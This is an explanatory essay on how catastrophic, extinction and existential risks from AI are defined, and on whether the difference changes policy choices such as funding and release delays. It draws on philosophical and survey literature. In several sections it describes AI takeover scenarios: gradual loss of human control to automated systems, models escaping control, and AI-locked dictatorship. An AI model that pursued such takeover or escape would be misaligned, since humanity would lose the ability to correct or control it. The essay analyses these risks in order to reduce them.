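# Catastrophic and Existential Risks from AI: Whether the Difference Changes Policy

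## Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control that survivors could never reverse. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry about both. A terrorist group might use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills billions of people but leaves billions more to rebuild. AI systems that do not share human aims might also gain effective control of the world, which researchers call an AI takeover, and humanity might not survive.

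Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe differ enormously in what humanity would lose, but many writers hold that they call for nearly the same action now. Disagreement about that claim is partly moral and partly about evidence, but a fair amount comes from inconsistent vocabulary. One author sets the threshold for "catastrophe" at ten million deaths and another at five billion, and writers often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

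### How large a global catastrophe has to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an early survey of the field that ranges from asteroids to totalitarianism. They use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is too small to count, and one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage is large enough. They don't set an exact threshold between the two. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. Their list includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

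In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Nothing in history comes near that, so they acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk from past frequencies and instead use near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology. Their pandemic figures come from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the threshold is a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. With a little over 8 billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths.

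Work on AI tends to use less demanding definitions of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population *affected*, with recovery still possible, and its examples include mass unemployment and AI-enabled surveillance as well as events that kill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Statutes use even lower thresholds.

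An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a third of humanity, about 2.7 billion people, would pass all of these tests except Shulman and Thornley's. A worldwide collapse of employment with few deaths could count as catastrophic for Grey and Segerie, and perhaps for Chin, but not for a forecaster who defines catastrophe by the number of deaths. Two forecasters who expect the same events may therefore publish probabilities of "AI catastrophe" that differ tenfold.

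Extinction, in the strict sense, means the death of all humans and so needs no threshold, though some forecasting surveys also count a fall below 5,000 people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on the strict sense. They argue that a population too small or too damaged to reproduce is on its way to extinction, but whether it gets there depends on biology and on whatever technology remains.

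### What makes a catastrophe existential

The standard definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A later version of his definition refers to *premature* extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In passages collected in a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord leaves the exact threshold vague but requires that most of the potential be lost. A collapse with a remote chance of recovery would still count, as would something that kept civilization at its present level if humanity could otherwise have gone much further.

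The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, which avoids the word "potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that this definition picks out the wrong events. Humanity must end some day, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so what matters is extinction that comes too early. The definition also shouldn't depend on the species boundary, because nobody would lose anything merely because our descendants evolved into something biologists no longer called *Homo sapiens*. Greaves therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

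The repaired version is still too narrow, because extinction is only one way to lose the future. Greaves gives three others:

- a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns;
- a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world;
- climate change that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

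Her preferred definition uses expected value. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A vaccine programme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has an expected value of 100 lives saved.

Applied to the whole future, the idea is that an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the value one could otherwise expect. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event, X for immediate and painless human extinction, and α for the fraction that counts as large (Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would each be reasonable). Then C is an existential catastrophe if

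E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

The left side is the expected loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction. Any event nearly as bad as extinction qualifies.

A case that Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" shows why "potential" is better measured by expected value than by the best future still possible. A global dictatorship takes over and will very likely last as long as humanity does, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover, extinction and a lasting dictatorship are each worth 0, and an overthrow restores the full 100. The takeover then cuts the expected value from 100 to 1, a 99% loss, which is an existential catastrophe on either choice of α. Measured by the best future still possible, the takeover would have destroyed no potential, since a free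 and flourishing future remains possible.

The formula needs one correction, because it can count the discovery of an existential catastrophe as an existential catastrophe itself. The dictators' inner circle might know that AI technology has made the regime permanent while everyone else still hopes it will end. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future collapse, even though the takeover has already done the damage. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how the future would go if the event happened, counting only what the event would cause and not what news of it would reveal.

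Her approach conflicts with that of Shulman and Thornley, who say that a catastrophe was not existential if humanity *ever* recovers from it, even after many millennia. On their reading, if the rebels won despite having only a 1% chance, no existential catastrophe took place. Greaves would say that one did, and that an equally large stroke of good fortune followed it. A historian looking back could use either definition, but an official has to decide before anyone knows whether the rebels will win, and only the definition based on probabilities is useful for that.

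Greaves acknowledges that using extinction as a benchmark assumes extinction would be enormously bad. That assumption may not hold on a person-affecting view, on which benefits and harms matter if they fall on people who exist or will exist anyway, but the loss of people who are never born does not. Someone with this view could still regard a permanent world dictatorship as one of the worst possible disasters, but would need a different benchmark for how bad it is.

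### Two distinctions and four AI cases

The definitions draw two separate distinctions, one about whether anybody survives and the other about whether the loss is permanent. Writers often conflate them. Convergence Analysis points to blog posts and a podcast that say "existential risk" and mean extinction. It also cites a paper on laboratory-made pandemics that gives each such pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", without making clear whether the phrase means extinction.

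Humanity may never recover from a catastrophe, even if some people survive it. This is easy to miss because extinction rules out recovery, and people wrongly infer that survival guarantees it. Four AI cases show how catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe differ.

| | Humanity can recover | The loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive** | An AI-assisted pandemic kills a third of humanity | An AI takeover leaves people alive but powerless; a dictatorship built on AI becomes permanent |
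| **Nobody survives** | No clear case | Extinction follows an AI takeover |

The pandemic belongs in the top left corner only if we assume the survivors rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki would count them as recovered once they had enough capacity to sustain a viable civilization, even if its institutions and technologies differed from today's. They also warn that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never come. Calling a collapse permanent requires explaining what would stop people from rebuilding.

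An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a humanity that is numerous, healthy and even prosperous but has permanently lost any real influence over where civilization goes, along with any realistic means of winning it back. This could happen without a sudden disaster. Governments and firms could hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until the institutions through which people might take the decisions back no longer work. People delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change their minds, so the loss becomes existential only when that power is permanently gone.

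The dictatorship falls in the same cell, though in this case some humans remain in charge. Bostrom's 2002 paper classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as "endurable", though extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would move one column to the right if AI systems made its overthrow impossible. Lock-in is the usual name for a bad political or moral order that becomes permanent, possibly with few deaths. A regime's column depends on whether anyone can ever remove it, rather than on how cruel it is.

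The bottom left cell is nearly empty, but Greaves describes a case that could belong there. If intelligent and sentient machines replaced humanity and went on to live good lives in large numbers, she observes, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Most of the value of the future might remain without humans. Sienicki and Sienicki instead treat biological extinction as the end of humanity's prospects for the hazards they study. That seems the safer working assumption for the takeovers that worry most researchers. Even the replacement scenario may still involve the deaths of eight billion people, which would be very bad on almost any moral view.

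The table has a counterpart in arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity, having suffered a civilization-scale catastrophe, still avoids every permanent outcome. In an invented example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, the first part is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the chance of a gradual, bloodless loss of control is 2%, the total is 3%, and a forecast of mass deaths would leave out two thirds of it.

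Confusing the probability of catastrophe with that of existential catastrophe can also lead to large errors. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. A reader who mistook the first figure for the risk of full-scale war would underestimate that risk by a factor of fifty.

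### The question for someone who has to decide

However much the kind of risk matters morally, it affects the decisions of an official, a funder or a company only if they would act differently on learning which kind they faced. Suppose an official is deciding what tests a developer must run before releasing a new model, a charitable foundation is dividing a fixed budget, and the developer is choosing how many months to delay the release. All three have been planning for the pandemic in the top left corner of the table, and then they learn that the real danger is extinction after a takeover. The official might ask for different tests, the foundation might move its money, and the company might wait longer, or they might all carry on as before.

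Their answers will depend in part on whom they count. To someone who counts only people now alive, extinction is about three times as bad as a pandemic that kills a third of them. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born may see a gap thousands or millions of times larger. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that the size of the gap depends on how much weight we give to possible future people.

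A fair comparison also has to hold other factors constant. An official asked to consider a takeover instead of a pandemic will probably change her mind about how likely the event is, how much warning there will be and which precautions work. If she then changes her policy, she may be doing so for one of those reasons, and she might have made the same change for a takeover that she expected humanity to survive and reverse.

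## The argument that both risks call for the same response

Writers who think the distinction makes little practical difference usually accept that extinction would be far worse. Their claim is about what anyone should do next, and it rests on three premises:

- AI could cause either outcome within the lifetimes of people now alive, so even someone who cares nothing for future generations has a strong reason to prevent extinction.
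- The same AI systems, and the same failures by the people who build and govern them, could lead to either outcome, so a measure that prevents one tends to prevent the other.
- Governments, companies and charities spend far too little on preventing either, so cheap measures that would reduce both risks are still available.

If all of this is true, the official, the foundation and the company should take the same next step whichever outcome they fear. They might choose different steps later, once they had taken all the cheap measures.

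### Two versions of the argument

Scott Alexander gave a widely discussed version of this argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them justified work on AI risk with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority. Alexander thought they rarely needed it. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he argued, AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, which is reason enough to worry without considering the distant future.

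He then looked for a choice on which a longtermist and a "thoughtful short-termist" would disagree. Suppose a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or cut by one percentage point the risk of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Relieving the poverty is worth 1 billion × 0.1, or 100 million deaths averted, and reducing the risk of war is worth 10 billion × 1%, which is also 100 million. The short-termist has no preference between them, while the longtermist, who also counts the people who would never be born, strongly prefers to reduce the risk of war.

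Alexander doubted that anyone would face such a choice, since nobody can offer to end poverty for a billion people with certainty. He had included that offer to make the sums balance. He then considered a more realistic case, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of an apocalypse. With 7 billion people alive, that saves 7,000 lives on average, and the charities GiveWell recommends could save as many for about $30 million. But he thought that spending $30 million on preventing extinction would probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million, in which case the short-termist would also want to spend the money that way.

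Short-termists and longtermists disagree more often than the nuclear example suggests. If the poverty programme reached 2 billion people, the short-termist would clearly prefer it and the longtermist would still choose to prevent the war. They disagree whenever poverty relief does more for people now alive, but not enough more to outweigh the loss of future generations. If that loss is very large, this covers many cases. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that preventing extinction does much more good than poverty relief for the same resources, even for the present generation.

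In *"Is this risk actually existential?" may be less important than we think*, Miquel Banchs-Piqué (2023) applied a similar argument to two AI disasters. He complained that effective altruists spend too long working out whether a risk is existential. If the answer takes a lot of research, he argued, the risk must be enormous either way. His example is a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that doesn't share our aims but that we know will never try to kill us. We would live alongside it as ants live alongside us. Even if we expected to escape that condition eventually, he would find it odd to put less effort into preventing it than into preventing extinction.

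A reader objected that Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. If the subjugation is permanent, the example therefore compares two existential catastrophes and shows nothing about survivable ones. The objection doesn't apply if humanity escapes, but the intuition is less convincing in that case. Someone who expected freedom to return within a century could sensibly spend less on preventing the subjugation than on preventing extinction, if both efforts drew on the same fund. Banchs-Piqué's inference also ignores probability, since a risk that is hard to classify can still be very unlikely. He does limit his claim, however, saying that resources are finite and that the distinction matters less than people think only while the world devotes too little to very large risks in general.

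### How well the premises hold

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) gives good support to the claim that the danger is near. It surveys threats from pandemics to asteroid strikes and finds that nearly all the identifiable risk could materialize in the near future. People who care only about the near future, or only about their own communities, therefore have reasons to support most of the precautions. A few precautions require such large sacrifices that perhaps only benefits to the far future could justify them. Baum's examples include giving up a dangerous technology and building advanced refuges, protected shelters where a small group could survive and rebuild.

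The danger has to be large as well as near, at least for someone who counts only the living. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Holden Karnofsky says he is convinced of the importance of extinction-level risks such as advanced AI mostly because he thinks they are very big and very neglected. He is less sure that people should work on such risks if they are very small. A longtermist can justify working on smaller risks. One reader of Alexander's post observed that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe over thirty years could leave AI as a longtermist's top priority, but that this is much less clear for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

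The agreement therefore depends on forecasts of the risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about how likely these threats are may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. Longtermists would be affected too, because the standard argument for their view, as Greaves and Tarsney set it out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, starts from the premise that technology has raised existential risk to worrying levels. But if estimates of the risk fell, short-termists would generally lose interest before longtermists did.

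The claim about common causes is harder to defend. It has some merit, because an AI system too weak to kill millions of people is also too weak to kill everyone. A test that catches the lesser capability therefore gives warning of the greater one, unless the system behaves well until it can win outright. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic or existential risks and other harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and says that researchers can help reduce existential risk by tackling present problems, without making existential risk a global priority. Its examples include facial recognition that governments could use to track people, and fake images and videos. Limits on surveillance might well make a permanent dictatorship harder to establish, but it is hard to see how a rule against fake videos would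 stop an AI takeover, so harms that are studied together may still need different remedies.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe several ways that AI could bring about disaster, including misaligned systems acting on their own, people misusing AI, careless organizations and competitive pressure to deploy. These, they write, "need not share the same causes or require the same safeguards". Their typical sequence runs as follows:

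1. A hazardous process involving AI starts to affect the real world.
2. The effects spread widely, and people fail to stop them.
3. A civilization-scale catastrophe follows.
4. Humanity fails to preserve or recover what it needs for a viable future, and the outcome becomes existential.

A measure that works at the start of this sequence reduces both risks. A measure that helps survivors rebuild works only at the end, so it makes an existential outcome less likely without changing the probability of catastrophe. Another reader of Alexander's post gave refuges as an example. If you think a rise in deaths from 99% of humanity to 100% is no worse than a rise from 80% to 81%, a shelter that saves the last few people is hardly worth building. And a gradual loss of control may involve no catastrophe to prevent.

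Writers on both sides most readily accept the premise that societies spend too little on reducing these risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) refers to "persistent underinvestment" in reducing extinction risks, including those from AI, and uses an economic model to explain it. A parent who expects to die can still invest for her children. If she expects humanity to die out, her children won't be there to benefit, so she has less reason to invest in anything that pays off late. Prevention is a long-term investment, so a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. The model offers a reason for underspending but doesn't measure its size. The effect should also be weaker for a catastrophe that leaves heirs alive, so societies may neglect the two risks for different reasons.

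### Fragile agreement and suspicious agreement

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, warned against relying on the premises even if they are all true today. He doubted that longtermists and people focused on the near term agree about what is best to do, and he called any such agreement "a very fragile state of affairs". More money, new evidence or a change in technology could end it.

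The amount of money spent matters because the first funds go to measures that everyone wants, while later funds go to measures that achieve less. A contributor to the careers organization 80,000 Hours made this point in a comment on a related post. He estimated that the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities for reducing existential risk. After tens of billions of dollars, further donations might achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. A donor who counts only people now alive could then reasonably go back to buying malaria nets, while a longtermist would keep funding existential risk reduction.

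MacAskill described how new evidence might end the agreement. Suppose AI progress slowed considerably over the following decade and the near-term risk turned out to be low. People who had joined the cause because they feared for their own lives would have no particular reason to stay, and longtermists would move to the next best way of protecting the future. He also worried that some newcomers would decide they wanted advanced AI sooner. He advised promoting goals and not merely the means that currently serve them, citing the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hostile to one of the best clean technologies available.

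But MacAskill also makes a convergence claim. He prefers promoting longtermism to promoting *strong* longtermism, which holds that protecting future generations is the key moral priority rather than one of several. This is partly because the two recommend the same actions most of the time "on the current margin", meaning for the next bit of money or effort. His disagreement with Alexander is therefore partly about how long people can rely on such overlap.

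Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, was wary of the advice that people should work on existential risk whether they care about future generations as much as their own or not at all. Lifland called this "suspicious convergence". The best option by one standard is usually not the best by another (the safest car is rarely the cheapest to run), so when two very different sets of values lead to the same answer, somebody may have chosen the answer first and found the reasons afterwards.

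This is a reason to check the conclusion, but it doesn't refute it. Two standards can easily favor the same option if there are only a few options or if they rank nearly everything alike, and both conditions could hold for precautions against AI. Lifland made a rough comparison of work on existential risk with other causes. Leaving out future people, he found it about as cost-effective as the alternatives, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. That result is much too close to guarantee that short-termists and longtermists would fund the same things.

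He also questioned Alexander's two reasons for dismissing the $30 million case. He said it isn't obvious that spending $30 million would cut the risk by more than one in a million. He also said that the case can't be dismissed just because nobody can reliably calculate such small numbers. A single day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by even less, and people still have to decide whether to do it.

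Lifland also worried that people who ignore future generations may put too much into preventing disasters like nuclear war, which could kill billions but would usually leave humanity able to recover. Alexander replied that his own longtermism came down to thinking extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". But he thinks this difference seldom affects what people should do, a claim we can test for particular measures.

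### A test for when the distinction matters

Let k, the loss ratio, be the number of times worse extinction is than some given catastrophe that humanity survives. We can then score any measure as follows:

score = (cut in catastrophe risk) + k × (cut in extinction risk)

Both cuts are in percentage points. "Catastrophe" here includes only events with survivors, to avoid counting extinctions twice. If k is 3, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 points is worth as much as cutting catastrophe risk by 0.3 points.

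Consider two invented measures that cost the same. Measure A is a programme of vaccines and disease surveillance to protect against pathogens designed with AI. It cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1.0 percentage point and the risk of extinction by 0.1. Measure B is a set of tests for AI systems that might try to escape human control, and it cuts the two risks by 0.2 and 0.4. The scores are equal when

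1.0 + 0.1k = 0.2 + 0.4k

which gives 0.8 = 0.3k, or k ≈ 2.7. Below that value A is better, and above it B is.

In the second pair, Measure C is a security rule that stops criminals from stealing advanced AI models and makes it harder for the models to escape. It cuts the two risks by 1.0 and 0.2. Measure D costs the same, but loopholes exempt half the companies, so it cuts the risks by only 0.5 and 0.1.

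| Loss ratio k | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 400.2 | 201 | 100.5 |

C is better than D for every value of k because it does more to prevent both outcomes. Two people could therefore disagree completely about the value of future generations and still choose C over D.

The distinction therefore changes the ranking of two measures only if one is better at preventing catastrophe, the other is better at preventing extinction, and k is larger than the first measure's lead on catastrophe divided by the second's lead on extinction. For A and B, that threshold is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7.

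How large k should be is a difficult moral question, but a threshold of 2.7 is low enough that the definition of catastrophe can decide between A and B, even when a person's values stay the same. For someone who counts only people now alive, k is 3 if the catastrophe kills a third of humanity, and she narrowly prefers B. If it kills 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a catastrophe, her k is about 1.6 and she prefers A.

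The ranking also depends on the estimates. If B cut extinction risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.4, its advantage over A on extinction risk would shrink from 0.3 points to 0.1, and k would have to exceed 8 for B to rank above A. If B cut it by only 0.1, B would not rank above A at any value of k. Nobody can measure the effect of a safety test on extinction risk to a tenth of a percentage point, so people who agree about k may still rank the two measures differently.

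In these terms, Alexander and Banchs-Piqué assume that most real choices resemble the one between C and D. This is reasonable while measures like C still need money. MacAskill's warning about funding applies once C is fully funded and the foundation has to choose between A and B with its remaining money.

The score leaves out the quality of the world that survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example where this matters. Small terrorist groups have acquired the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. The world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasts. If surviving without the world government is worth 100 and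 extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The formula would still give the world government a positive score, because it counts only the extinction risk removed. The formula works for comparing measures that leave survivors with roughly the same prospects.

It also doesn't settle how much to spend. The choice between C and D never depends on k, but C's score rises from 1.2 when k is 1 to 201 when k is 1,000. An official could therefore be certain that C is the best measure available without knowing whether it is worth a million dollars or a billion. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022) gives an extreme example. If the future holds 10²⁴ expected lives, spending the entire annual output of the United States to cut existential risk by about five parts in a quadrillion would save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities do. Setting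 a budget requires a separate test that compares a measure's value with its cost.

The score needs another term to count the harm caused by delay. A company that holds back a model for six months may reduce both risks, but it also postpones any help the model would have given people who are ill or poor now, and some of them will die in the meantime. A higher value of k can justify a longer delay, even if everyone agrees on which precautions to take during it.

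## How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) ended his book *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two gaps is larger. He thought most people would choose the gap between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the gap between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

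If only people now alive count, the majority is right. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills 8 billion, so the loss ratio k is 8 ÷ 7.92, or about 1.01.

Parfit also counted everyone who might live later. He wrote that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's whole possible history lasted a day, we would be a fraction of a second into it. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Suppose the survivors of the 99% war rebuild completely, so that the only loss is the 7.92 billion people killed. Extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, so k is about 1.3 million.

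Parfit's claim about the gaps is weaker than that figure suggests. The second gap is larger than the first whenever extinction is more than twice as bad as the 99% war (k above 2). Someone could agree with him, set k at 2.5, and still prefer the vaccine programme to the control tests in the earlier example, where the threshold was about 2.7.

### Whether people who are never born lose anything

The simplest way to justify a very large k is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being they contain. On this view, creating a person who lives happily for fifty years is as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. Parfit himself raised the best-known objection, which is that if only the sum matters, some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people who all live extremely well. He called this the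 Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of the book looking for a theory that avoids it.

Averaging well-being instead of adding it up avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Parfit thought averaging was worse. It makes the value of having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since a happy past raises the average that the child's well-being has to exceed. It would also make how bad extinction is depend on whether future lives would be better than past ones.

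Person-affecting views keep k small. In his last essay, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit tests them with an imaginary case. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but the treatment leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, so human history ends when the last of us dies. On a strict person-affecting principle, one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Nobody here is worse off, so the principle implies that the end of humanity is no loss. Extinction by nuclear war would still be terrible on this principle, but only because of the deaths, so k is again 1.01.

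Parfit thought the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone was deeply mistaken. Suppose Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet the first child, if born, has no complaint, because that child would not have existed if Clare had waited. Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. A cheap, dirty energy policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from it would not have existed without it. If that policy is wrong, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

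This is a strong objection to the strict principle, but it isn't enough to establish a large k. Clare will have one child either way. Someone can believe that whoever exists should have the better life and still be indifferent to whether more people exist at all. Parfit recognized the difference and treated cases where the number of people changes as the hardest, and extinction is the most extreme of those cases.

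Some person-affecting views allow k to fall below 1. Many of their supporters hold that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. A reader of a forum post argued that anyone who accepts this should welcome extinction, since it would prevent all future misery and lose nothing that counts. A defender of such a view would need another reason to keep humanity going, such as the chance that people might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals.

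Extinction still matters if k is small. In that same post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated what preventing extinction is worth if future generations count for nothing. He took a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so in a sudden extinction each person would lose 32.5 years of life on average, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk by a hundredth of its size. Using his model, he estimated that saving one year of life would cost about $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

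At that price, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much health spending in rich countries. Lewis listed many reasons to distrust the figure, especially his guesses about the size of the risk and how much it costs to reduce. One reader put the risk of AI killing everyone within fifty years at 10% and assumed that $1 billion of safety research would cut it to 9.9%. That comes to $125 per life saved, compared with several thousand dollars for malaria nets.

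Another reader thought Lewis had left out most of the benefit. Work against engineered pandemics also prevents attacks that kill hundreds of millions of people, and because those are much more likely than extinction, counting them might raise the value of the work tenfold. For someone whose k is close to 1, most of the case for work aimed at preventing extinction may therefore come from the survivable catastrophes it also prevents.

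### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

Parfit expected a second group to agree with him, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. By their standards, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements probably lie in future centuries.

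In *The Precipice*, Ord also argues from what we owe to past generations. He draws on Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and applies it to humanity's some 10,000 generations. On this view, a generation that let humanity go extinct would fail the people who came before it. Ord thinks many ordinary moral views, not only utilitarian ones, already imply that extinction would be especially bad, though he disagrees with Shulman and Thornley about how far governments can act on such reasons.

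*The Paradox of Doom* raises a doubt about all of this. The past may be valuable only for the opportunities it gives people alive today, and people may already take the future into account in their present well-being. If so, extinction causes no loss beyond the loss to people alive at the time.

Neither Ord's argument nor the appeal to ideal goods gives a number for how bad the end of humanity would be beyond the deaths themselves, but we can calculate how large this extra loss would have to be, measured in deaths, to raise k to the 2.7 that separated the vaccine programme from the control tests. If k starts at 1.01, the extra loss would have to be as bad as about 13 billion deaths, more than the present population of the world. If the alternative to extinction is a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, k starts at 2 and the extra loss would have to equal fewer than 3 billion deaths. Someone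 who cares a great deal about the chain of generations, but not at all about how many people would live in it, could plausibly accept the second figure but not the first.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

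Each participant saw one version of the question. The control version gave only the three outcomes. Another added a reminder to consider the long term and a statement that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. A third included an assurance that, if anyone survived, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many people in each group judged extinction "uniquely bad", meaning they thought the second gap was greater.

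| Sample | Control | Long-term reminder | Excellent future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | not tested | 95% |

Anyone who judges the second gap greater has a k above 2. If only deaths count, k is 1.25 for a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. About three quarters of the British control group gave answers consistent with a k near that.

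Two more versions suggested why. When the victims were zebras, 44% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, and when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, 47% did. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people think first of the dead and dying, and hardly consider the long term unless someone brings it up. The sterilization result was weaker in the United States, at 29%, and the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

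The jump from 23% to 50% has another possible explanation. Participants who saw the reminder were told to think about the future, but they were also told that survivors could recover. A participant in the control group might have assumed that a world that lost four fifths of its people would never recover. On that assumption, the first gap is the greater one, even for someone who values the future highly. In the version with the excellent future, participants were even told that humanity does return to its original size. The study therefore can't fully separate people's values from their beliefs about recovery.

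The 77% also comes from people who were told that the future would be very good, so it would be a mistake to read it as most people's considered view. In a separate US sample, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present and, on average, were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance to treat extinction as different in kind from other disasters. About two thirds of the US participants said extinction within a century would be bad, and roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. The median US participant said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China, the median was 40%. In one experiment, some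 people first answered the same question about a risk that would kill a city of one million. This lowered the probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than before. Their priorities don't seem to depend much on their value of k.

### How much future there is to lose

Someone who counts every future life equally still needs to know how many lives to expect. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that the leading estimates of what prevention is worth are much too high. He attributes this to three mistakes: confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time, ignoring the background risk that remains after any one danger has passed, and neglecting how populations grow and shrink.

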